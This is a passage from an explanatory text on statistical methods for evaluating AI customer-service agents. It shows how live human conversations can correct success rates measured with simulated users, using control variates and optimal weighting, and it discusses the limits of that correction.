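On these tasks, the agent succeeds 62% of the time with people and 74% with the simulated user, so the correction is −12 points. The corrected rate is 76% − 12 points = 64%. A poor simulator makes this estimate less precise, but the estimate is still right on average because the shared tasks measure the simulator's error.

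The live conversations alone would give 62%, with a 95% interval of ±9.5 points. The corrected estimate has an interval of ±8.8 points, about what 116 live conversations would give. The gain in precision comes from the correlation ρ between the simulated and human results on the same tasks. Variance falls only if

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_s}{2\sigma_h}\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each kind of result. In the example, ρ is 0.57 and the threshold is about 0.50. If the agent had the same success rates but succeeded with both customers on only 50 tasks instead of 58, ρ would be 0.19. The interval would then widen to ±11.8 points, and the researchers would do better to ignore the simulated results.

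They can avoid this loss by giving the simulated results less weight when the correlation is low. With a weight λ, the estimate becomes

$$\hat p_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda(\bar s_N - \bar s_n)$$

Here $\bar h$ is the live success rate, and the two simulated rates come from the large and small sets. In the example, the best weight is about 0.57. It gives an estimate of 63.1% ± 8.0 points, as precise as about 142 live conversations. With a correlation of 0.19, the best weight would be much lower and the simulated results would add almost nothing, but they would not do harm. (These figures treat the best weight as known. Estimating it from 100 tasks adds a little uncertainty.)

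Statisticians call the simulated result a *control variate*. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang applied the idea to language evaluation in 2018 by combining automatic scores with human judgments, but saved only 7–13% of the cost. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same kind of correction to machine-learning predictions. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) cites newer work that uses human data to draw conclusions from simulated answers.

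The saving may be modest for conversations too, because people differ so much. In 34 cases from Dou and colleagues, two people worked on the same mathematics problem with the same assistant. In 12 cases, one person got the right answer and the other didn't. That much disagreement implies that two people's results correlate at about 0.3 at most. A single simulated conversation is unlikely to predict a person's result better than another person's conversation does.

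Averaging several runs of the simulated user on each task would help, since the average is a better estimate of the task's difficulty than a single run. But if the correlation between different people's results on the same task is 0.3, even a perfect estimate of each task's difficulty would reduce the variance by only about 30%. To do better, the simulator would also have to predict how a particular person will behave.

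Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard tasks. If hard tasks make up a larger share of this set than of the full set, researchers should calculate the correction separately for each difficulty level and weight it by that level's share of the full set. They should also keep these conversations separate from any they used to improve the simulator, or the correction will make the simulator look more accurate than it is.

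A correction that works for one agent may not work for another. Suppose a new version stops asking customers for their order number. Many real customers would leave it out, but a simulated customer who always volunteers it would hide the problem. Applying the old 12-point correction would then overestimate the new version's success rate, so comparing the two versions requires live conversations with both.
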